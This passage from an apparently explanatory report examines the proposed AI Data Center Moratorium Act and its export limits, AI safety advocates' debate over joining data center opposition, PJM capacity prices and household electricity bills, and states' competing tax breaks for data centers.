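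They could succeed, because one Congress cannot bind the next, and a later Congress could lift the ban even if none of the conditions had been met. The bill's main effect would be to change what happens when Congress does nothing. At present, construction continues if Congress deadlocks, so the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's veto both protect the companies. Under the Act, a deadlock would keep construction frozen, and the companies would need Congress to pass a law before they could resume building.

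The bill would also help people who have no interest in a freeze. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's water and energy use, emissions, noise, jobs and land deals. Towns that now negotiate with little information could use those figures. The department could also demand documents, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. But the bill sets no fine for a company that builds during the freeze.

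### The limits on exports

A company could evade a national ban, like a local one, by building elsewhere, perhaps in the Persian Gulf instead of Ohio. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez try to prevent this by limiting exports. Their bill would require the Commerce Department to block shipments of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage systems to any country without laws comparable to those the bill demands of Congress, if the equipment is for use in AI data centers or in training or running AI models at scale. The limits would also cover resale between foreign countries and transfers within a country.

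The export limits would take effect as soon as the bill became law. Probably no country has comparable laws on all these subjects, and the United States would not have them yet, so at first the rule would stop nearly all such exports, including those to allies. The Trump administration plans the opposite, which is to export complete packages of American AI. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026) says the limits would stop a global race to build an AI "that destroys the planet".

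The export limits are the sponsors' main answer to the charge that a pause would hand AI to China or the Gulf states, and they make the bill more serious than a domestic ban alone. But they have gaps, because Chinese companies make their own chips and factories in Taiwan make many of the chips that American companies design. Their effect would depend heavily on how far the Commerce Department could control goods made abroad. People also dispute whether a freeze would slow AI much even with such controls.

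### Support in Congress

The Senate bill had no co-sponsors by late April, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, 2026) lists nine House co-sponsors, all Democrats: André Carson, Steve Cohen, Jesús García, Dan Goldman, Adelita Grijalva, Jim McGovern, Terri Sewell, Rashida Tlaib and Bonnie Watson Coleman. The House referred its version to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees.

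The same day, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, unexpectedly endorsed a national pause. Party leaders did not follow him. Siegel (2026) reports in *Pallone plots data center crackdown* that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said he had not taken that position, and that Chuck Schumer told union leaders Senate Democrats "have not said, 'Don't build data centers.'" By the end of July, Pallone wanted to try regulation first and keep a moratorium as a threat.

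The November election improved the bill's chances, because Democrats won both chambers. On November 17, McGovern and Chellie Pingree of Maine called for a national moratorium at a Food & Water Watch event (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan, called for one too. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the House floor, and Pallone is likely to chair Energy and Commerce. A hearing or even a House vote is therefore plausible in 2027.

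Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium on data centers, according to the Washington Examiner article on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page. His spokesperson said the pause should last until Congress guarantees that data centers will not raise taxpayers' rates. Hawley has pressed witnesses about who is liable when AI agents go rogue, but that condition does not mention AI. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan says a coalition that demands accountability is not the same as one prepared to halt construction nationally.

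The Act is still very unlikely to become law soon. Both versions expire when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The Act would then need 60 votes in the Senate, where the much milder Ratepayer Protection Act got only 57. Trump would almost certainly veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

### Should AI safety advocates join the opposition?

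People who fear a catastrophe from AI disagree about whether to join the fight over data centers at all.

AI safety advocates who would join the movement against data centers point to its political power. Opponents of data centers pack county meetings and win ballot measures, while AI safety advocates have mostly lobbied for technical bills that few voters follow. Some of these advocates would accept bans they do not consider good policy in exchange for a say in what the bans contain. A county's moratorium could, for example, include a clause against releasing untested AI models there. The county probably could not enforce the clause, but people would start asking what an untested model is.

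This plan has practical problems. Many states limit a ballot measure to a single subject, so a clause about AI models could get the whole measure thrown out. A developer could also challenge the clause in court if the county cannot enforce it, and residents who only wanted quiet might be unhappy that their new allies added it.

Masley, a writer who fears advanced AI but is best known for correcting exaggerated claims about its environmental effects, thinks the backlash is neutral to somewhat harmful for AI safety, though he stresses that he is unsure. He argues that most opponents object to data centers themselves and rarely mention dangers from advanced AI when pollsters ask open-ended questions. The Annenberg surveys support his argument, since opposition to local data centers rose sharply while pessimism about AI stayed flat. The polls suggest that, contrary to the Brookings theory, most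 people do not treat data centers as a stand-in for AI, though some surely do.

If opponents of a data center have different aims, a local victory can help only some of them. When the data center moves 50 miles away, nearby residents get what they wanted, but people who fear the AI model gain nothing, and may be worse off if the new site has weaker rules. Masley adds that a few very large campuses are fairly easy to find and monitor, and that pressure to spread computing across smaller buildings would make it harder to know where companies train their most capable models. That would also hurt advocates of an international AI treaty, because inspectors would probably check compliance at data centers.

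Masley also worries that bans could crowd out better laws. Voters may decide that a politician who wants to ban data centers is the toughest on AI, and see regulation of the models as a soft alternative or as unnecessary. He admits this is a guess. The Act requires both a freeze and federal approval of AI models, but a politician can easily support the freeze without the approval requirement.

He also dislikes the movement's statistics. Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a petition for the Act, warns that AI could consume more water than 18.5 million households. If data centers' water use tripled from the Berkeley laboratory's 2023 estimate, it would reach about 680 billion gallons a year, more than 90% of it at power plants. Divided among those households, that is roughly 100 gallons a day each, a third of what a typical American family uses at home. Advocates who repeat such claims risk their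 credibility on a subject where they already have to ask people to believe something strange.

Masley allows that a national moratorium with strict export controls might be good policy, but says anything less would do little to slow AI. Sanders's bill contains both, so Masley's objections apply more to local bans and the movement's arguments than to the bill. However, he has in mind controls that stop China from catching up, while the bill would also cut off allies.

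Some AI safety advocates also fear that the cause will become partisan. Sanders is one of the best-known figures on the American left, and they expect opponents to use his bill to dismiss all AI regulation as left-wing environmentalism. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* supports a moratorium but raises a similar concern. It argues that rural conservatives oppose data centers because they want a say over their own land and water, and that a bill about wealth redistribution, job displacement and climate justice could come to feel like "someone else's cause".

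So far the right has not abandoned the issue. *The BAAJA Data Center Trap* (Symons, 2026) reports that Kevin Roberts, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, told Republicans after the election that they had made an "underappreciated mistake" on data centers. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, now spends 75% of his time fighting data centers and AI. Both parties may compete for angry voters, which would be better for a pause than a split along party lines. But Hawley's version suggests that Republicans would join on their own terms, leaving out AI safety.

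### Does blocking buildings govern AI?

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from the left. In Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, Holly Buck, a professor of environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, calls a moratorium a "massive strategic blunder." She argues that it would worsen the concentration of wealth it aims to stop, and that companies would move the environmental damage to places with cheaper labor and weaker protections. She would regulate AI as a public utility instead. A moratorium could plausibly concentrate wealth even if every country joined, because Google and Microsoft already own many data centers and a new competitor could not build its first.

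In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) welcome the local campaigns but call them only a starting point. (This is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They suspect that AI companies would rather fight over buildings than over whether AI should replace teachers and doctors. The companies can lose many proposed sites without serious harm. Blocking construction will also give less control over AI if smaller models that run on phones and personal computers reduce the need for giant data centers. Schneier and Sanders want states to regulate AI, governments to tax AI computation, and the public to control AI systems of its own.

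Taylor tells Buck that she likes the idea of democratic control, but that people need leverage first. The industry has money and access to the president, while residents have the power to disrupt construction. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) also says that a moratorium is a way to gain control over AI and "isn't the end goal". Taylor also disagrees with Buck more fundamentally. She wants people to be free to keep AI out of schools and workplaces, whereas she reads Buck as wanting everyone to have access to it.

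The reply about leverage is strongest for a national moratorium, since a township can demand a noise limit but has no power to set up federal testing of AI models. But a Congress with enough votes to freeze all construction over Trump's veto would probably have enough to regulate AI directly, and would not need the leverage. Supporters can answer that a freeze is simpler than regulation and easier to explain to voters, so it might pass first. A credible threat of a freeze could also get companies to negotiate, even if the freeze never passed.

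Pallone is already trying to use the threat this way. But the "federal guardrails" he wants in return are pollution rules, siting standards and protections for ratepayers. If the companies agreed to all of them, construction would continue and AI would be no more regulated than before.

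## Do data centers raise household electricity bills?

Vance, Hawley and Pallone want very different things for data centers, but all three say data centers should not raise household electricity bills. Whether they do depends on where the household is. In the region where PJM runs the grid, data centers have probably raised bills since June 2025, by roughly $9 a month for a typical home. Nationally, the most careful study of the years up to 2024 found that data centers slightly lowered residential electricity prices.

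### Why a large new customer can push bills either way

A household's bill covers the electricity itself and the wires that deliver it. In PJM's territory, the wholesale cost has three main parts: energy (the electricity that plants generate), capacity (payments to plants for being available when demand peaks) and transmission (the high-voltage grid). The January *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, puts the total wholesale cost for 2025 at $82.67 per megawatt-hour, or about 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), of which 60% was energy, 16% capacity and 22% transmission. Local utilities add the cost of their own lines, and state regulators decide how much of the total each kind of customer pays.

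Much of this cost stays the same however much electricity people use. A power line costs the same to build and maintain whether it carries half its capacity or all of it, so a new customer who helps pay for it can lower everyone else's share.

Suppose a utility sells 10 terawatt-hours (10 billion kWh) a year at an average cost of 10 cents per kWh, so it must collect $1 billion. A data center adds 2 terawatt-hours a year, a steady draw of about 230 MW. If serving it costs 7 cents per kWh, the utility's costs rise by $140 million and the average falls to 9.5 cents. A home that uses 10,000 kWh a year, roughly the typical amount, saves $50. If serving the data center costs 15 cents per kWh, the utility's costs rise by $300 million, the average rises to about 10.8 cents, and the same home pays $83 more.

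The example assumes that everyone pays the average price. If the utility charged the data center the full 15 cents, households would still pay 10.

The cost of serving a new customer is low when the grid has spare capacity, because existing plants only have to run more. It is higher when the utility has to build plants and lines, and higher still when turbines and transformers are scarce. In much of the South, utilities own their power plants and regulators set prices to cover the utilities' costs, so the arithmetic above is a fair guide to the effect on bills. But in most of PJM's territory, plants sell into a market where one price applies to everybody. If a data center pushes up that price, existing customers pay more for the power they were already using.

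### The country up to 2024

Researchers at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2025 that electricity prices tended to rise more slowly in states where electricity use grew. This does not show that growth holds prices down, because developers look for cheap power and data centers may cluster in states where prices were already low.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) tries to get around this problem with an "instrument", meaning something that steered data centers toward some states but had no other connection to electricity prices. The instrument is the length of interstate highway that the 1947 federal plan gave each state. Fiber-optic cables usually follow the interstates, and data centers need fiber, so states with more planned highway tended to get more data centers. Officials drew the map 70 years before the electricity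 prices being studied, so those prices could not have influenced it.

Watten and colleagues first predicted each state's data center capacity from its planned highways, then checked whether residential electricity prices were higher or lower in states with more predicted capacity. Highways also attract people and businesses, which could affect prices, so the researchers adjusted for population and economic output. They compared states only with others in the same region, using data on the 48 contiguous states from 2015 to 2024.

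They found that 10% more data center capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4% (95% interval: about 0.1% to 1.2%). Their explanation is the one in the worked example, and among large utilities, total costs did rise more slowly than sales. Residential prices also tended to fall when businesses and factories used more power, which suggests that households were not widely subsidizing large customers.

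Watten and colleagues also calculate that the growth of data centers from 2019 to 2024 cut the average household's rates by 6%, but that figure is less reliable. They describe the growth as 160%, but the 1.6 in their calculation is a difference on a roughly logarithmic scale, which means about a fivefold increase. The 6% is also based on their estimate for the whole decade, and the effect they estimated using only 2019 to 2024 was half as large.

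The main weakness is the instrument, highway mileage, which only loosely predicts where data centers are located. Its F statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 7.8, and researchers generally want at least 10. Watten and colleagues also used a test designed for weak instruments, which still ruled out a price increase. But tests of this kind can't show whether highways affect electricity prices in some other way, and a weak instrument magnifies the bias from even a small effect of that kind. They checked one possibility, that states with more highway had built more wind, solar or gas plants, and the result held.

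The regional comparison also has a drawback. The study treats Texas, California, New York and Florida each as its own region, so they have no neighbors to be compared with. They add almost nothing to the main estimate, even though Texas is one of the largest data center markets in the country.

Simpler comparisons in the same paper show almost no effect. When data centers grew within a state, its prices fell by about a tenth as much as the highway method implies, and year-to-year changes show no effect. Watten and colleagues think the benefit takes time to arrive, but the true effect may be close to zero and the highway method may exaggerate it. None of their estimates suggests that a state's own data centers raised its residential prices, so the study is better evidence against a national increase before 2025 than for a saving of any particular size.

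Watten and Blanford, two of the paper's three authors, work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities. Utilities profit from growth, so readers might want independent researchers to repeat the work. Still, the paper includes the comparisons that weaken its main result.

It also warns that the effect could reverse. Buyers of gas turbines may wait as long as seven years. Transformers are scarce, tariffs have raised the price of solar panels, and federal action has stalled approvals for wind and solar projects. Any of these can push the cost of serving a new customer above the previous average. Prices could also rise if utilities build for data centers that never open.

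### How PJM's capacity price works

Such limits on supply already affect PJM. For each capacity auction, PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year and sets the amount of capacity it needs in proportion. Power plant owners offer capacity at various prices, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Every accepted plant in a given area receives the same price. Utilities and other electricity suppliers pay the bill and pass it on to their customers. A planned data center therefore starts to affect the price as soon as PJM includes it in the forecast, even before construction begins.

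The table's prices come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), which lists prices since 2018. The data center figures are the market monitor's, mostly from the July edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). "New" means demand beyond what existing data centers used when PJM made the forecast. Each year begins on June 1.

| Year | Price per MW-day | Auction total | Data centers in forecast | Of which new | Cost attributed to data centers |
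|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – | – | – |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7,927 MW | 4,654 MW | $9.3 billion |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 11,993 MW | 7,892 MW | $7.3 billion |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 17,071 MW | 13,018 MW | $6.5 billion |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 21,470 MW | 16,436 MW | $6.3 billion |

A small increase in the capacity price costs customers a lot because it applies to every plant. PJM bought 138,318 MW for 2028–29, so an increase of $100 per MW-day would cost $13.8 million a day, or about $5 billion a year. If data centers needing 10,000 MW caused the increase and paid the same price as everyone else, they would pay only about $365 million of it. Other customers would pay the remaining $4.7 billion, mostly to plants that already existed.

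Very few new sellers have entered the market so far, even though the price is eleven times higher. The latest auction attracted 525 MW of new plants and upgrades, less than 0.4% of what PJM bought, and left the region 6,831 MW short of its reliability target. PJM held the auction about 23 months before the power was due, while the usual lead time is more than three years. A company that ordered a gas turbine after seeing the price could hardly have had a plant ready in time.

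The price would have been even higher without a cap, which PJM agreed to after Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania filed a complaint. PJM estimates that an uncapped auction would have cleared at $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in the Chicago area, and would have cost $13.3 billion more while buying only 77 MW more. But the estimate uses offers that companies made knowing there was a cap, and PJM says they might have bid differently without one. PJM also warns that a cap can discourage investment, so the cap may save households money now but prolong the shortage.

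### How the market monitor reaches his estimates

Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion (38%) of the $16.4 billion cost of the 2028–29 auction to data centers. Over the last four auctions, he attributes $29.4 billion (46%) of the cost to them.

PJM's market monitor recalculates each capacity auction with data centers taken out of the demand forecast. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives the results for earlier years. Including data centers raised the cost of the auction for 2026–27 by $7.27 billion, or 82%.

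Most of the money relates to data centers that did not exist yet. Utility Dive reports that these data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the auction for 2027–28. Over the first three of the four auctions, they accounted for $21.3 billion.

How much of the cost is attributed to new or existing data centers depends on which ones PJM's market monitor removes from the calculation first. The 2027–28 auction fell 6,517 MW short, and existing data centers made up only about 4,050 MW of the forecast. Removing them alone would have left PJM short and the price probably still at the cap, so by that calculation they added nothing to costs. Removing the 13,018 MW of expected data centers ends the shortage and lowers the price. It is reasonable to attribute the shortage to new data centers because it began when they were added, but an existing data center uses as much capacity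 as a new one of the same size.

More troubling, customers are paying for demand that may never appear, partly because developers often request the same power in several places. PJM lowered its 2027–28 forecast after the auction, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid under pressure*, but the auction price stands. In November, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it took data centers out of the forecast, saying that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

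The table also shows that the cost attributed to data centers falls by a third even though the forecast for them nearly triples. This is partly because, once the price reaches the cap, more data centers worsen the shortage without making the auction more expensive. From 2026–27 there has also been a minimum price, about $175 per MW-day in the latest auction, which limits how far the cost could fall without the data centers.

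Data centers are PJM customers and pay capacity charges, so they will bear some of the $6.3 billion themselves. People often assume that other customers pay all of it, and Bowring encourages that reading in *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs* (Egan 2026), where he says that data centers are not paying it themselves and that it falls on all PJM customers. PJM's figures for 2028–29 imply a forecast peak of about 166,000 MW, of which data centers are 13%. If all of those data centers open and pay in proportion to their share of the peak, they will cover roughly $2.1 billion of the auction's cost, and everyone else will pay about $4.2 billion more than they would without data centers. If only the existing ones are running, other customers will pay nearly all of the $6.3 billion.

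### What else raised the price

Recalculating an auction without data centers also assumes that power companies would have behaved the same way. If they had expected less demand, some owners would probably have closed old plants sooner, and the price would not have fallen as far as the recalculation suggests. Bowring accepts that supply might eventually have tightened anyway, but he argues, as RTO Insider reports, that this would have happened slowly enough for the market to respond.

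Data centers caused only part of the first and largest jump in price. Before the 2025–26 auction, PJM changed how it rates power plants and began counting many as less dependable. The monitor estimated that this change alone raised the auction's cost by about $4.4 billion, according to Utility Dive.

That $4.4 billion overlaps with the $9.3 billion for data centers, so the two can't be added together to conclude that everything else cost $1 billion. Suppose a bridge can hold 10 tons and collapses under two 6-ton trucks. Removing either truck would have prevented the collapse, so each is fully responsible by the monitor's method, and the shares add up to 200%. Similarly, data centers and PJM's stricter ratings each matter more when the other has already made supply tight.

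Some analysts put most of the blame for higher bills on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that errors in PJM's model of the grid cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They rebuilt the model, and SemiAnalysis sells access to their version to its energy clients. Even if their estimate is right, it does not rule out data centers as another cause of higher bills. It does suggest that PJM could lower bills without turning any data center away.

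According to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by the New Jersey government, PJM acknowledged in May that its present market design cannot secure enough supply, citing the fact that its auctions commit to a price for only one year at a time. A high price for one year gives little security to a company borrowing money to build a plant that will run for decades.

The coal capacity offered fell by about 3,500 MW between the last two auctions, mainly because of planned closures, but the gas capacity offered rose by more than that. Some of the gas increase came from converted plants and higher ratings for existing ones.

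### From the auction to a household's bill

Capacity is a modest part of the bill, despite the large auction totals. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour. Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $11.11 less if data centers had not raised the price of capacity. For a home that uses 10,000 kWh a year, that comes to about $111 a year, or $9 a month, if the utility passes on the average cost.

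The actual figure varies by utility. PJM notes that customers whose suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price. State regulators may also assign households a larger or smaller share of the cost. The monitor's $11.11 figure excludes any effect of data centers on energy and transmission costs, though Utility Dive quotes Bowring as saying that data centers have raised those too.

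Data centers were not the main reason wholesale power costs rose sharply in 2026. The total cost rose by $38.34 per megawatt-hour from the first half of 2025, including $23.47 for energy and $13.22 for capacity. Data centers' effect on capacity can explain at most $11 of the total increase, or 29%. In 2025, more than half of the rise in energy prices came from fuel and similar running costs.

Carrier Management reports that PJM's power prices jumped 76% in the first quarter of 2026 "due to rampant demand from data centers". The monthly figures do not fit that explanation well. Energy averaged $155 per megawatt-hour in January, more than twice the price a year earlier, but by March it was back to $40, almost the same as in March 2025. Data centers run all year, so the winter spike probably had more to do with weather and fuel, though extra demand makes such spikes worse.

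The capacity charge is steadier. It jumped from about $4 to $18 per megawatt-hour in June 2025, when the first of the high auction prices took effect, and has stayed near or above $18 since. Utility Dive expects bills to change little when the latest price takes effect in June 2028, because it is close to the previous price. Households will keep paying the higher charge, but it should not rise much further while the cap lasts.

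Egan cites a Heatmap News figure that retail electricity prices in PJM's territory have risen about 49% in five years, compared with 33% nationally. The gap fits the view that PJM has a particular problem. But capacity prices were low for most of those five years, so data centers' effect on them cannot explain the whole gap.

### Why the two findings are compatible

Watten and colleagues' national study could not have detected the increase that the monitor describes, because its data end in 2024. Capacity in PJM still cost $28.92 per MW-day then, and the first year of high capacity prices began in June 2025.

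The studies also cover different places. An average across 48 states can fall while prices rise in PJM's 13. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a report by the energy consultancy E3, cites a recent Lawrence Berkeley study that broadly supports the view that rates have generally not risen most where demand grew, except in the PJM region. Watten and colleagues may give PJM too little weight because they left out households that buy power from one company and delivery from another. These households account for about 7% of residential sales, and several PJM states allow that arrangement.

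The two analyses differ most in how new demand affects the price. Watten and colleagues mainly measured cases where a new customer's cost is averaged with everyone else's, while the monitor measured a case where a shortage sets the price for all. Watten and colleagues' appendix covers this second case, explaining that a large jump in demand in a competitive market adds two costs: the new customers' own power at the old price, and the increase in price multiplied by all the power everyone buys. The second cost is close to zero when new plants are quick and cheap to build, but in PJM it came to billions of dollars.

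Virginia, which belongs to PJM and has more data centers than any other state, fits both accounts. Watten and colleagues found that its electricity prices had risen by about the national average through 2024. In December 2024, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, which audits state programs for the legislature, concluded that the state's data centers were paying the full cost of their service under existing rates. But it expected other customers to help pay for new power plants and transmission lines. It estimated that by 2040 a typical household served by Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month, after inflation. The upper figure assumes that data centers keep growing quickly, which was far from certain even before the local bans of 2026.

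A working paper from Georgia Tech found, according to E3, that retail rates in a subset of US counties rose slightly on average after a first data center arrived. The increase could reflect the early years of a project, when a utility has paid for new equipment but sells little extra power. It could also be that the statewide averages Watten and colleagues used hide local increases. E3 thinks more research is needed to put a firm number on the effect of today's large clusters.

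### The data that would settle it

Retail prices for 2025 and 2026 would be the most useful new evidence. Researchers could add them to Watten and colleagues' study and estimate the effect separately for PJM and for states where utilities own their power plants. If prices rose with data centers only in PJM, its market would be the more likely cause. If they rose in both, scarce turbines and transformers would be a better explanation, and the savings of the previous decade would probably be over everywhere.

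The forecasts should also be checkable. PJM expected data centers to need 7,927 MW in the year that ended May 31, 2026, and utilities metered what the data centers actually used. If PJM published the metered total, the public could see how much of the $9.3 billion attributed to data centers that year paid for demand that did not materialize.

Dividing the cost between data centers and households requires knowing what the data centers pay, and utilities often keep that confidential. If regulators had the contracts, or at least the total that data centers pay each utility, they could compare those payments with the cost of serving the data centers.

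It will take years to learn whether high prices lead companies to build new power plants. If they finish enough of them by the early 2030s, capacity should become cheaper, and data centers might lower bills in PJM, as they seem to have done elsewhere. If the shortage lasts, households will keep paying scarcity prices, even if they use no more power than they did before the data centers came.

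## Why towns and states undercut one another

If a state in PJM's territory turns a data center away and the developer builds in another PJM state, electricity capacity gets scarcer in both, but only the second state collects the taxes. A state therefore has a reason to compete for a project even when the region would be better off without it. But if the taxes are too small to cover the local harm, every state has a reason to refuse, even when the country would gain.

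### A bidding war in numbers

Suppose a company will build a data center in one of two neighboring states. Each year, it would bring the host state $100 million in tax, cost the host $40 million in noise, water and higher bills, and cost the neighbor $30 million. If neither state offers a tax break, the host gains $60 million a year and the neighbor loses $30 million, for a combined gain of $30 million.

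Now suppose the states compete by giving back some of the tax. A state that gives back 50 still gains 10 by hosting. A state that gives back 70 loses 10, so it would have been better off if nobody had proposed the data center. But it would lose 30 if the data center went next door, so it still prefers to host. Each state will keep raising its offer until it gives back 90, because at that point the host loses 30, the same as its neighbor.

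If the two states had agreed to offer nothing, they would have come out 30 ahead between them. The host could then have paid the neighbor 45, leaving each state 15 ahead. Without the agreement, they are 60 behind between them because the company keeps the 90.

The harm to the neighbor makes this bidding war unusually destructive. If none of the harm crossed the state line, neither state would give back more than 60, and both would end at zero.

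Next, suppose the data center brings its host no tax revenue. The host would lose 40 and the neighbor 30, so each state does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Nobody builds the data center, even if it is worth 200 to the rest of the country and would leave the country as a whole 130 better off. As with the bus depot, outsiders who value a project at more than 70 could compensate both states and still gain.

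A tax benefit between 10 and 40 produces a different problem. If the benefit is 25, a state loses 15 by hosting the data center and 30 if its neighbor hosts it. Both states would prefer that neither host it, but each would host it to keep it from going next door. Both would refuse it if each could trust the other to do the same.

Bidding can also lead a state to refuse data centers, because it uses up the tax benefit. A state that has given back 90 of the 100 in tax revenue keeps only 10 to offset a cost of 40, so its residents have good reason to oppose the deal.

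### What states give away

Texas is one of 37 states that offer tax exemptions for data centers, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and most of them waive the sales tax on equipment. These tax breaks are large because the computers are expensive. Epoch AI puts the computing hardware for one gigawatt at about $30 billion, so a 6% sales tax on it would be $1.8 billion, and the company would owe tax again each time it replaced the machines.

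Many legislatures passed these exemptions when data centers were much smaller. Between 2014 and 2022, the Texas exemption cost $5 million to $30 million, according to Popular Information's *How data centers are blowing a hole in state budgets*. In April 2025, LeRoy and Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that tracks business subsidies, warned in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* that the industry's growth was invalidating states' cost estimates. The group's July 2026 update, which AutoInformed summarizes, has newer figures for several states. The earlier forecasts for Texas and Ohio come from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) and The Deep Dive's *Ohio Gave Tech Giants $2.3 Billion in Tax Breaks*.

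| State | Earlier forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | About $330 million for fiscal 2026 | $2.5 billion |
| Ohio | $136 million for 2025 | $1.57 billion |
| Texas | About $130 million for 2025 | Just over $1 billion, rising to $1.3 billion in 2026 |

Virginia estimates that it and its local governments gave up nearly $2 billion in tax revenue through data center tax exemptions in fiscal 2025. Fourteen states with exemptions publish no comprehensive annual figure, so nobody knows the national total.

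When a state exempts data centers from sales tax, the exemption often covers the sales tax that local governments add, so towns lose revenue too. Georgia's localities expect to lose $1.1 billion in 2026 through exemptions the state awarded. Towns also grant their own tax breaks. In Oregon, local property tax abatements for Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta totaled $616 million between 2016 and 2025.

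States get few permanent jobs in return for these tax exemptions. Signal Ohio found that Amazon promised Ohio 1,058 jobs, but the other facilities with exemptions pledged an average of about 30 each. Halbert (2026) points out in *Data center tax breaks cost Ohio schools* that the exemption cost Ohio more in 2025 than the annual gap legislators had left in school funding.

National Taxpayers Union (2026), a group that campaigns for lower taxes, denies that these exemptions are subsidies. It argues that states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax, for good reason, and that data centers get the same treatment. Economists generally prefer to tax what consumers buy rather than what businesses use to produce it, since otherwise the tax is built into prices at every stage. But many states tax the computers an accountant's office buys. Fortune (2026) notes that in many states, data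 centers must also meet a minimum threshold to qualify. A rule that helps only large investors looks more like an attempt to attract them than like ordinary tax policy.

### Do tax breaks change where companies build?

These figures count tax that states did not collect. They are losses only to the extent that the companies would have bought the equipment in the state anyway.

A Texas program called Chapter 313 let school districts limit a company's property taxes for ten years. The state made up most of the lost revenue, so districts had little reason to turn down a weak application. In *Bargaining and the Effectiveness of Economic Development Incentives* (2018), the political scientist Nathan Jensen estimated that 85–90% of the projects would have gone to Texas even without the tax break.

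In *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020), the economists Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar compared counties that won a large subsidized project with the runners-up. The average deal cost $178 million for 1,500 promised jobs, and employment in the project's industry rose by roughly that number. But they found no strong evidence of wider economic growth. Miklian cites both studies to support the view that governments often pay companies for location decisions the companies have already made.

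Tax breaks may influence the location of data centers more than they influenced most Chapter 313 projects. Many of those projects were wind farms or petrochemical plants, for which Texas had other advantages, while a data center can go almost anywhere with enough power and fiber. In 2019 Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated that 90% of the investment by data center companies using the state's exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. If that is right, Virginia would not have collected most of the revenue it appears to have lost, even without the exemption.

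The Virginia estimate is compatible with a bidding war, because a tax break can decide which state gets a data center without affecting whether the company builds it. By Epoch AI's ratios, a 6% sales tax on the computers would add about 4% to the total cost of a project. That could decide the choice between two similar states, but it is unlikely to stop companies from building when they are raising their capital spending so fast. A state that ended its exemption alone might therefore lose many projects, but if all 37 states with exemptions ended them together, they might lose few, except perhaps to other countries.

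Companies themselves argue that tax exemptions help states compete. Microsoft, which spent 41 hours lobbying on Wisconsin's exemption, said the exemption made the state "more competitive with other states", according to Popular Information. Critics in Texas reply that companies come for the cheap land. *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that opponents in other states also point to signs that a lot of construction would go ahead without the exemptions.

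Ohio and Pennsylvania are now testing whether tax exemptions attract data centers. In June 2025, Ohio Governor Mike DeWine vetoed a provision that would have ended his state's exemption, arguing that data centers were essential to Ohio's competitiveness. After newspapers reported what the exemption cost, he paused it for new applicants in May 2026. A month later, Pennsylvania's legislature voted to repeal its own tax breaks (Corbley 2026, *Tax Breaks for Data Centers Are Ending, With More States Revoking Them*). If developers keep choosing the two states at the same rate as before, the exemptions were mostly a waste of money. The comparison will be difficult, though, because both states changed other data center policies around the same time.

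### Why truces fail

States have tried to stop bidding against each other. In 1991 New York, New Jersey and Connecticut agreed not to lure away one another's companies, but the agreement soon collapsed. In 2019 Missouri and Kansas stopped subsidizing companies that moved across the state line within the Kansas City area. That truce worked better, but in 2024 Kansas offered to pay up to 70% of the cost of new stadiums for Missouri's professional football and baseball teams.

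A truce is hard to keep because each side can gain by cheating. In the example, if both states promise to offer nothing, either can break its promise, give back 10, and finish 50 ahead instead of 30 behind. The other state may not notice in time, since many states do not publish what they give away and developers negotiate in secret. A state can also keep its promise on one tax and cheat on another. AI Now Institute's *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators* lists sales tax exemptions, corporate tax credits, utility tax exemptions and property tax abatements, among others. That list leaves out cheap land, such as the one-dollar site in Waterloo.

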